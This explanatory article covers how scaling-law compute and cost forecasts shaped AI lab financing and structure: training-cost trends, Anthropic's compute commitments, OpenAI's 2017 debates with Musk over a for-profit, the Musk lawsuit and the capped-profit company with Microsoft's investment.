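# How scaling forecasts shaped AI lab fundraising, corporate structure and governance

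## How a prediction about computing power becomes a need for money

A scaling forecast is an AI laboratory's prediction of how much computing power its future models will need, what that power will cost and how much revenue it will bring in. The leading laboratories have planned around such forecasts since 2017. That year, the leaders of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and later made ChatGPT, concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year to reach their goal. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI face the same costs but have richer parent companies. The forecasts influenced each laboratory's choice of funders and legal form. People disagree about whether the resulting contracts and investors also limit what a laboratory can later decide about safety.

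### What a scaling law predicts

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software feeds text through the model in tokens (words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error, which researchers call the loss. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the model produces text for users. Training and running the model both use computing power, or compute, which people measure in arithmetic operations, chips, electrical power or dollars.

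*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. At these rates, running a model has used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training.

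Most of that team worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, guided the project. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a power law, a curve on which multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. They fitted one formula each for model size N, training data D and compute C:

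L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants with no deeper meaning, and each formula holds only while the other two ingredients are plentiful. The need for money begins with the small exponent on compute. Doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the curve held that far.

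Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the advice on how to spend a given budget. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most of any increase into bigger models: with ten times the compute, 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models and fitted a different formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

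Here E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data. The fit implied that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, each by about 3.2 times when the compute budget grows tenfold. Kaplan's team had used one training schedule for every run and many very small models, which biased their result toward larger models. To test the new rule, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the older Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. Because it is a quarter of Gopher's size, it also needs only about a quarter of the compute to produce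 each token.

This showed laboratories how to get more from the same spending on compute, but it did not reduce their demand for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a fixed training budget, and that developers now train small models for far longer because they are cheap to run.

The fits deserve some caution. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed some of Hoffmann's fitted numbers and confidence intervals, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, not theorems. Kaplan's team estimated that their own formulas would contradict each other and fail at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. The largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, several hundred times more.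 The 2020 constants therefore no longer apply, and a laboratory that invokes "the scaling laws" today is relying on later fits and on the record of recent models.

### Performance, cost and revenue

A scaling law can support a forecast of performance but not of cost or revenue, because its formula includes no prices or customers. People who discuss scaling often conflate the three. Even the support for the performance forecast is narrow, since the formula predicts only a model's loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about. Tests of later models, rather than the scaling laws themselves, have largely shown that it does.

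*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate of training costs. It covers 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. For each model, it estimates the price of the chips, servers and networking, counts only the value this hardware lost during the final training run, and adds the cost of electricity. Costs measured this way grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead gave a factor of 2.5 a year but made individual costs about twice as high, so the growth rate is more certain than the cost of any one model. The main estimate omits staff, failed experiments, data and the data center building.

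This accounting also spreads the hardware bill over many uses. By this measure, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost about $40 million, but the machines that trained it cost about $800 million to buy, which somebody had to pay up front. Cottier's team expected training costs measured the first way to reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. Amodei had said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to $1 billion within the year.

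Newer estimates of growth are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020 and training cost 3.5 times. Chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023, which accounts for most of the gap between the two. The 3.5 figure is compatible with the earlier 2.4, since the older sample covers earlier years and includes systems other than language models. Company spending has also grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's total bill for compute and infrastructure, research and customer service together, rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

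Suppose a laboratory's first serious training run costs $10 million, and it trains one new model a year at the industry's pace.

| Years after the first run | Cost growing 2.4 times a year | Cost growing 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $24 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $58 million | $123 million |
| 3 | $138 million | $429 million |
| 4 | $332 million | $1.5 billion |
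| 5 | $796 million | $5.3 billion |
| 6 | $1.9 billion | $18.4 billion |

At either rate, every run costs more than all the earlier ones put together. The current model could pay for the next one only if it earned 2.4 or 3.5 times its training cost within a year, after all other expenses. Few young companies manage that, so the money comes from outside. If the laboratory also had to buy its hardware at twenty times the cost of the run, as with GPT-4, the fifth-year run in the slower column would require about $16 billion up front. Small changes in the assumed rate also make a large difference, since across Cottier's confidence interval alone the fifth-year run costs between $320 million and about $2 billion.

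This growth cannot continue forever. At 3.5 times a year, the cost of a run would rise from $10 million to $1 trillion in a little over nine years. Epoch AI estimates that the whole world's capital spending on AI is now close to $1 trillion a year.

Revenue is the hardest of the three to forecast. Early in 2026 Epoch AI extended recent trends in run-rate revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure) and found that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. Anthropic's revenue had been growing 10 times a year since it first reached $1 billion, though Epoch called the method aggressive and noted that growth had already slowed to 7 times a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, up from roughly $9 billion five months earlier. Even growth of 10 times a year would have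 produced only about $24 billion, half the actual figure, and loss curves could not have reduced that error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that growth had slowed by the third quarter.

### Ordering capacity before the customers exist

Small amounts of compute are available on demand, but for large amounts somebody has to build a data center, a power supply or a chip factory first. A laboratory that expects to need a large amount therefore cannot wait to see what customers want. Epoch AI estimated the delays as follows.

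| What has to happen | Size of the investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | about 2 years |
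| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. Epoch AI has since tracked actual construction through satellite images, permits and company statements, and reports that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to one gigawatt of power, about what a million American homes use. Using a cost model, it estimates that a typical site of that size costs $38 billion up front. It estimates the yearly cost at about $7 billion if the servers stay useful for seven years and $13 billion if they stay useful for three.

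A laboratory that wants a gigawatt at the end of 2028 therefore has to commit to it around the end of 2026, based on a revenue forecast, but its customers make no matching commitment. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while the company owes much of its cloud spending regardless. An amended filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

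Ordering too little computing power also harms a laboratory, because it has to turn customers away and its research slows. Amodei complained in December 2025 that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's heavier ordering now looks right and that Anthropic will suffer for having underestimated demand.

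In its lead-time analysis, Epoch AI expected investors to respond to this uncertainty by investing in steps, checking the returns on each before paying for the next. Anthropic's case was somewhat different. It announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch later traced nearly $50 billion of borrowing connected with the plan, much of it arranged before revenue jumped. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That may be right, but the lenders were not relying on Anthropic's forecast alone. In the largest deal, worth $34.5 billion, the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion. Lenders charged 8.5 percent interest on the unprotected part and 5.75 percent on most of the rest.

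### The terms of the money

The ways of raising money differ mainly in who loses if the forecast is wrong. With donations and equity, the person who provided the money bears the loss. A donor gets no ownership and no right to repayment, while an equity investor gets a share of the company, which rises or falls in value with the company's fortunes.

Debt reverses this, since the borrower must repay the loan with interest however the business does. The borrower often also pledges property as collateral, which the lender can take after a default. A convertible note starts as a loan and turns into shares later, on terms set in advance. Such notes can make accounts look alarming. Mowshowitz traces an $80 billion loss on Anthropic's books to notes that the company had to revalue because its shares had risen, though its cash flow in that half-year was positive by $3.9 billion.

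The most important form of financing for compute is the lease, a contract to pay for the use of someone else's property over a fixed term. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed that had not yet begun. Leases can also be combined with debt. In the Broadcom deal, a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go toward repaying the lenders. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to raise the purchase price, but it commits to five years of fixed payments.

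A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A company files an S-1, which includes its accounts and a list of risks, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The commission does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of every S-1 must state this.

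### What the records can prove

Much of what outsiders know about these forecasts comes from lawsuits. Court exhibits, such as emails, notes and contracts, record what a named person wrote on a given day, before anyone knew the outcome. That makes them the best evidence of what people believed and wanted. But lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, and an email estimating that a project will cost billions shows only that its writer believed the estimate or wanted the reader to believe it.

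Audited accounts are stronger evidence about money because an outside accountant has checked them, but they cover only past periods. OpenAI's audited results for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. They became public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* classes them as "reported, not filed" because OpenAI has not put them before a regulator in a public document.

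Company posts show what a company was willing to say publicly, and when. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 and had not set the price or number of shares. Investors learned much more in private. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter and a company forecast of $10.9 billion for the second.

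Leaked figures like these, often from investor presentations, are frequently the only source for a lab's own forecasts. But the labs that produce them are trying to raise money, and the leaks may be incomplete. Epoch AI had to base its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on press reports of projections that the company itself labeled "optimistic". The 2026 figures can be checked against the S-1. The two quarters add up to $15.7 billion, and the filing shows $16.28 billion for the half-year, so the forecast was slightly low. However, it covered a quarter that was already well under way, when revenue is much easier to predict than in the year a new data center opens.

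## OpenAI's 2017 cost estimate and the fight over a for-profit, 2015 to 2018

### The nonprofit and its donors

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its staff as a startup would. He and Musk launched OpenAI that December with the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others. Their goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

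Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI announced the $1 billion but never received most of it. In a March post responding to Musk's first lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) put his donations at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) gave the total from its tax filings as about $133.2 million for 2016 to 2020, or 13 percent of the pledge.

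Before the launch, Musk had doubts about OpenAI's legal form and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. The others saw having no investors as an advantage, and the draft announcement described OpenAI as free from any obligation to generate financial returns. They also didn't expect computers to be the main expense. In February 2016, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever told Musk that big computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas from top people. That September, Microsoft offered $60 million worth of cloud computing over three years for $10 million, on the condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition.

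### What a video game taught the founders about compute

Sutskever changed his mind about machines within about a year, largely because of Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. OpenAI was building a program that learned the game through self-play, playing against copies of itself and adjusting after each win or loss. Self-play needs no human examples, so the amount of practice depends only on how many games the computers can run.

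In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the team was working on a simplified one-against-one game with a very small neural network. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. The program also kept improving as the team added machines.

Sutskever credited 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. Until recently, he argued, a big cluster had let a laboratory run many experiments at once but had not made a single large experiment any faster, so universities could still compete with Google. Researchers had now learned to make hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) work together, so an experiment could be 100 times bigger and take about the same time. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk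 answered the next morning that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

### The estimate of July 12, 2017

A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email with the subject line "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI (2024) published in December as part of its public defense against Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they are doing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover. With fast enough machines, he thought, people would find the right algorithms, much as physicists would work out the universe with a big enough particle accelerator.

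His immediate request was to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. After that, hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, but he saw reason to believe that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". Epoch AI now puts the up-front cost of a single one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion.

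Sutskever gave no yearly figures, but $12 million could grow to a total of $10 billion if spending tripled every year. The running total would pass $10 billion in the seventh year, and about two-thirds of all spending would fall in that year. Such growth could help reconcile the July email with OpenAI's March 2024 post, where the company wrote that everyone had understood in 2017 that the mission would take billions of dollars per year. The email contains only a total, and a smaller one than the post suggests, but under exponential growth a $10 billion total would mean spending billions per year by the end.

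The low total depended on a very optimistic forecast for chips. Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four to five years, a gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. He thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce AGI, and that researchers would need another two to four years to find the right algorithm. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for recent chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 each year, which compounds to about seven times over five years. Speed and performance per dollar are different measures, but that difference can't plausibly account for a gap this large. Sutskever also predicted in the email that robotics would be completely solved within three years.

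Sutskever correctly predicted that spending would rise but greatly underestimated how much. He had no scaling law to work from, since Kaplan's team didn't publish their formulas until 2020. He based his forecast on the Dota results, Google's and Facebook's recent work with large clusters, and his reading of the field's history.

### A for-profit company, and who would run it

The day after the estimate, Brockman met Musk to discuss a merger with Cerebras, a startup designing a chip for neural networks. Sutskever had written that exclusive access to the Cerebras design would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors, if the design was real. Brockman and Musk also discussed OpenAI's structure. Brockman afterward told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later, Sutskever's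 task list included designing the for-profit and negotiating with Cerebras. When the Dota program beat the world's best one-against-one players on August 11, Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

The founders were fairly close on how much money to raise. At the end of August, Zilis sent Musk a list of seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to resolve, and only one was about the amount. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to start with much more than $100 million, since the data center they needed would cost that much by itself. Zilis thought a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them. The other questions were about how long Musk would have control, how many hours he would work for the company, and how to divide the shares. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

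At the 2026 trial, Brockman described a meeting from the same weeks. Musk was demanding full control, and the others refused, according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* (2026). Musk had just given each of his co-founders a Tesla Model 3, which Brockman took as an attempt to win their favor, and Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla to give Musk.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50 and 60 percent of the company. On September 13 he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, because the board would grow to 12 or 16 members and his share of the votes would fall to about a quarter. But he also wanted every new director to be approved by all but one of the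 existing directors, so any two of his four appointees could have blocked the new seats that would dilute his control. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the project.

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but on September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They argued that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that although he said he did not want that, the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. They also told Altman that they could not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries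 and operations in the meantime.

The cost forecast could not have settled this argument, because two people can agree that a project needs $10 billion and still disagree about who should hold the votes. If anything, the forecast made agreement harder by strengthening the bargaining position of whoever could bring in the money. At that point, Musk had supplied most of the cash.

### Donations, a coin sale and Tesla

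After the for-profit plan was dropped, the founders went back to seeking donations. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman told Zilis that the for-profit plan had irked Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky might give a larger sum, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Musk was scornful, saying that November, according to Brockman's notes, that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash himself and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a request for $10 billion.

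In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public to raise money. Zilis later described the idea as a way to buy compute in advance. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) states that the sale was meant to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and that Musk at first agreed and said it had solved the long-term funding problem. Several members of the safety team objected. By January 31 Musk also opposed it and predicted "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved.

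That same day Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, emailed Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind on its existing funding. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, he wrote, and its parent company could easily afford them because it earned about $20 billion a year. A for-profit startup would attract investors, he argued, but building a product would distract the researchers, and the investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for AI research out of car sales if self-driving worked.

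Musk forwarded the email, commenting that Karpathy was exactly right. By OpenAI's account, Musk offered a budget of $1 billion immediately, growing exponentially. He and Karpathy both worked for Tesla, and the merger would have given Musk the control he had failed to get in September. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already pointed out, when they discussed buying Cerebras through Tesla, that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. Neither the Tesla merger nor the Cerebras merger happened, and in March 2018 OpenAI was still waiting for a chip to test.

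A few weeks before Musk left the board in February 2018, Brockman told him that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, though he also urged OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit. By March Altman was working on shares with a fixed maximum return, the idea behind the capped-profit company of 2019. On December 17 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth, and Musk answered, "Sounds good". But nine days later Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that without a dramatic change OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to Google, and that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

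### The Charter and "AI and Compute"

OpenAI made a version of its forecast public in April 2018, when it published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles. Altman had sent Musk a draft on April 2, the week before. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote, "We anticipate needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission", without specifying the amount or where it would come from. In the same sentence, OpenAI promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, so the drafters evidently expected the money to create such conflicts.

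In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

This is a striking promise for a laboratory, but a narrow one. OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival was value-aligned, and nobody outside could enforce the promise. It does not oblige OpenAI to stop if its own safety work is behind. It would probably not have covered DeepMind, the competitor the founders worried about most. In their September 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship. The Charter also states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to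 have any influence, since safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Together, these passages commit OpenAI to raise and spend whatever keeps it in front until a rival it trusts is close to building AGI. A charity could then stop without owing anyone a return, but a company would be giving up what its shareholders had paid for. The draft does not explain how OpenAI would handle that.

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published "AI and Compute", which gave the numbers that the Charter lacks. They estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. They counted the arithmetic operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise worked from the number of GPUs and the training time. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled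 every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold over the period. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year. Amodei and Hernandez thought this growth could continue for several more years, because the largest runs still used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars. If it did continue and chips did not improve, a run that used $5 million of hardware would need about $7.6 billion of hardware three years later.

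The trend ended almost immediately. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied more than 500 times as much. Part of the earlier growth came from a one-time move from training on a handful of GPUs to training on hundreds, and the sample consisted of a small number of record-setting systems. Growth then resumed at a slower pace. Epoch AI's figure of five times a year since 2020 means that compute doubled every five months or slightly longer. Even this slower growth was enough to make Sutskever's $10 billion look small.

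### Reason or pretext

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking donations for a charity and then turning it into a business for their own benefit, which would make the need for compute an excuse.

Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private diary. On November 6, 2017, after talking with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie", and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In another entry that year he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer questioned him about that line at the trial, and Brockman testified that his stake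 was by then worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

OpenAI replied by publishing longer passages. Musk's filing had quoted him as wanting OpenAI to stay an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes, he asks how to move from a nonprofit to something that is philanthropic and also a B-corp or an ordinary corporation. OpenAI also argues that the "morally bankrupt" line referred to a scenario in which Brockman and Sutskever accepted Musk's conditions for staying a nonprofit and then converted anyway. They never accepted the conditions. At the time, they ranked a B-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting third.

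This shows that Musk did not oppose every for-profit. It is less convincing as evidence that the founders were honest with him. OpenAI maintains that their preference was no secret, but in the same entry Brockman predicted that Musk would "correctly" complain that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him.

The diary also has the most useful evidence on whether OpenAI needed the money. Brockman estimated that it would need no more than $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The estimate helps OpenAI's case, since its upper limit for a single year was more than donors gave in five. But the remark about speed helps Musk's, because it means there was no emergency in November 2017. The founders had time to keep trying donations, and they did so for some months.

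The forecast was probably sincere. Sutskever wrote it in a work plan before anyone had started bargaining over shares. Musk had no wish to make the others rich, yet he eventually named larger sums than they did, although large sums also helped his case for Tesla. The forecast also turned out to be too low, and someone looking for an excuse to create a for-profit would more likely have overestimated the cost.

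OpenAI's need for compute was real and ruled out a charity that lived on donations, but it does not explain why the founders should own large stakes in whatever came next. The letter of September 2017 is better evidence on this than the diary, because in it Brockman and Sutskever were confessing to the people they had been negotiating with. They admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pushed harder on control. The wish to get rich, together with distrust of Musk, influenced what the founders wanted in place of the charity.

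The courts have not resolved the question. Before the trial, OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to sue over his donations because he had given the money to intermediary charities, which took legal control of it before passing it on. The case still went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to keep up in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

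On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The cutoff dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim (The American Bazaar). The jury's role was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day and said substantial evidence supported it. Musk responded that Altman and Brockman "did in fact enrich themselves by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

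In a separate suit, two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolize the market for AI chatbots. The suit does not concern the nonprofit. Apple settled in September. The case goes to a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

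## OpenAI's capped-profit company and the Microsoft partnership, 2019 to 2023

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new company meant to raise the money that donors had not supplied. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It expected to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on cloud compute, staff and AI supercomputers. Sutskever wrote on Reddit that day that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment", TechCrunch reported. In October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019).

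### A company under a charity's control

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners share the profits but do not manage it. OpenAI's nonprofit became the general partner, and the investors and employees became limited partners. Most of OpenAI's staff, about 100 people, moved to the new company. They and all the investors signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. A large purple box at the start of the paperwork contained this warning.

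OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote when the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. In March 2019 the board had eight directors, of whom Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The five who did not included Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the partnership. OpenAI did not explain whether that investment counted as a stake.

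### The arithmetic of the cap

Each investor agreed in advance on a maximum return, expressed as a multiple of the money invested. For the first round, which included Hoffman's foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, the multiple was 100. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit. If the stake returned $5 billion, for example, the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

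This cap would take effect only if OpenAI's total profits were far larger than $1 billion, because each investor has a claim on only part of them. An investor entitled to 1 percent of all payouts would reach $1 billion only after OpenAI had paid out $100 billion. In 2019 OpenAI had no product and hoped to work out how to create a return once it had built safe AGI.

OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds, and it did. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". OpenAI never had a single cap for all investors, although the phrase "capped-profit company" suggests one. The post instead describes OpenAI as a company that negotiates caps with its investors.

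### Why investors would accept a limit

Suppose an investor thinks OpenAI has a 3 percent chance of returning 100 times the money and will otherwise return nothing. A stake bought for $10 million is then worth $30 million on average, with or without the cap. A second investor sees a 2 percent chance of a 100-fold return and a 1 percent chance of a 1,000-fold return. Without a cap, that investor would value the same stake at $120 million. The cap reduces this to $30 million, which is still three times the price.

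The cap therefore costs investors nothing unless they believe enormous profits are possible, and even those who do can find the capped investment attractive. OpenAI did believe this, and it reserved for the nonprofit the profits above the cap, which a skeptical investor would have valued at zero. It could also lower the cap as the risk fell. An investor who expects to receive either the full cap or nothing needs a 1 percent chance of success to break even with a cap of 100 times the investment, 5 percent at 20 times and about 17 percent at 6 times.

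This reasoning works best if one laboratory gets far ahead. If several build similar systems, competition lowers their profits, and investors can invest in a rival with no cap. OpenAI made a similar point in May 2025, when it was preparing to drop the caps, writing that the structure had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate.

### Microsoft's three investments

Microsoft had earlier refused to pay for OpenAI's growth. In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a huge increase in computing power for the Dota 2 project. Microsoft executive Jason Zander thought the cost made it a "non-starter", according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents. OpenAI took the project to Google. Early in 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated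 GPUs".

Scott changed his mind out of fear of Google. Fortune (2024) reported that in June 2019 he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates about how far Microsoft had fallen behind, and praised the ambition of OpenAI and Google's two AI laboratories. That month he and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Scott argued that Microsoft needed a customer whose demands it could learn from when deciding what infrastructure to build. Gates wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself.

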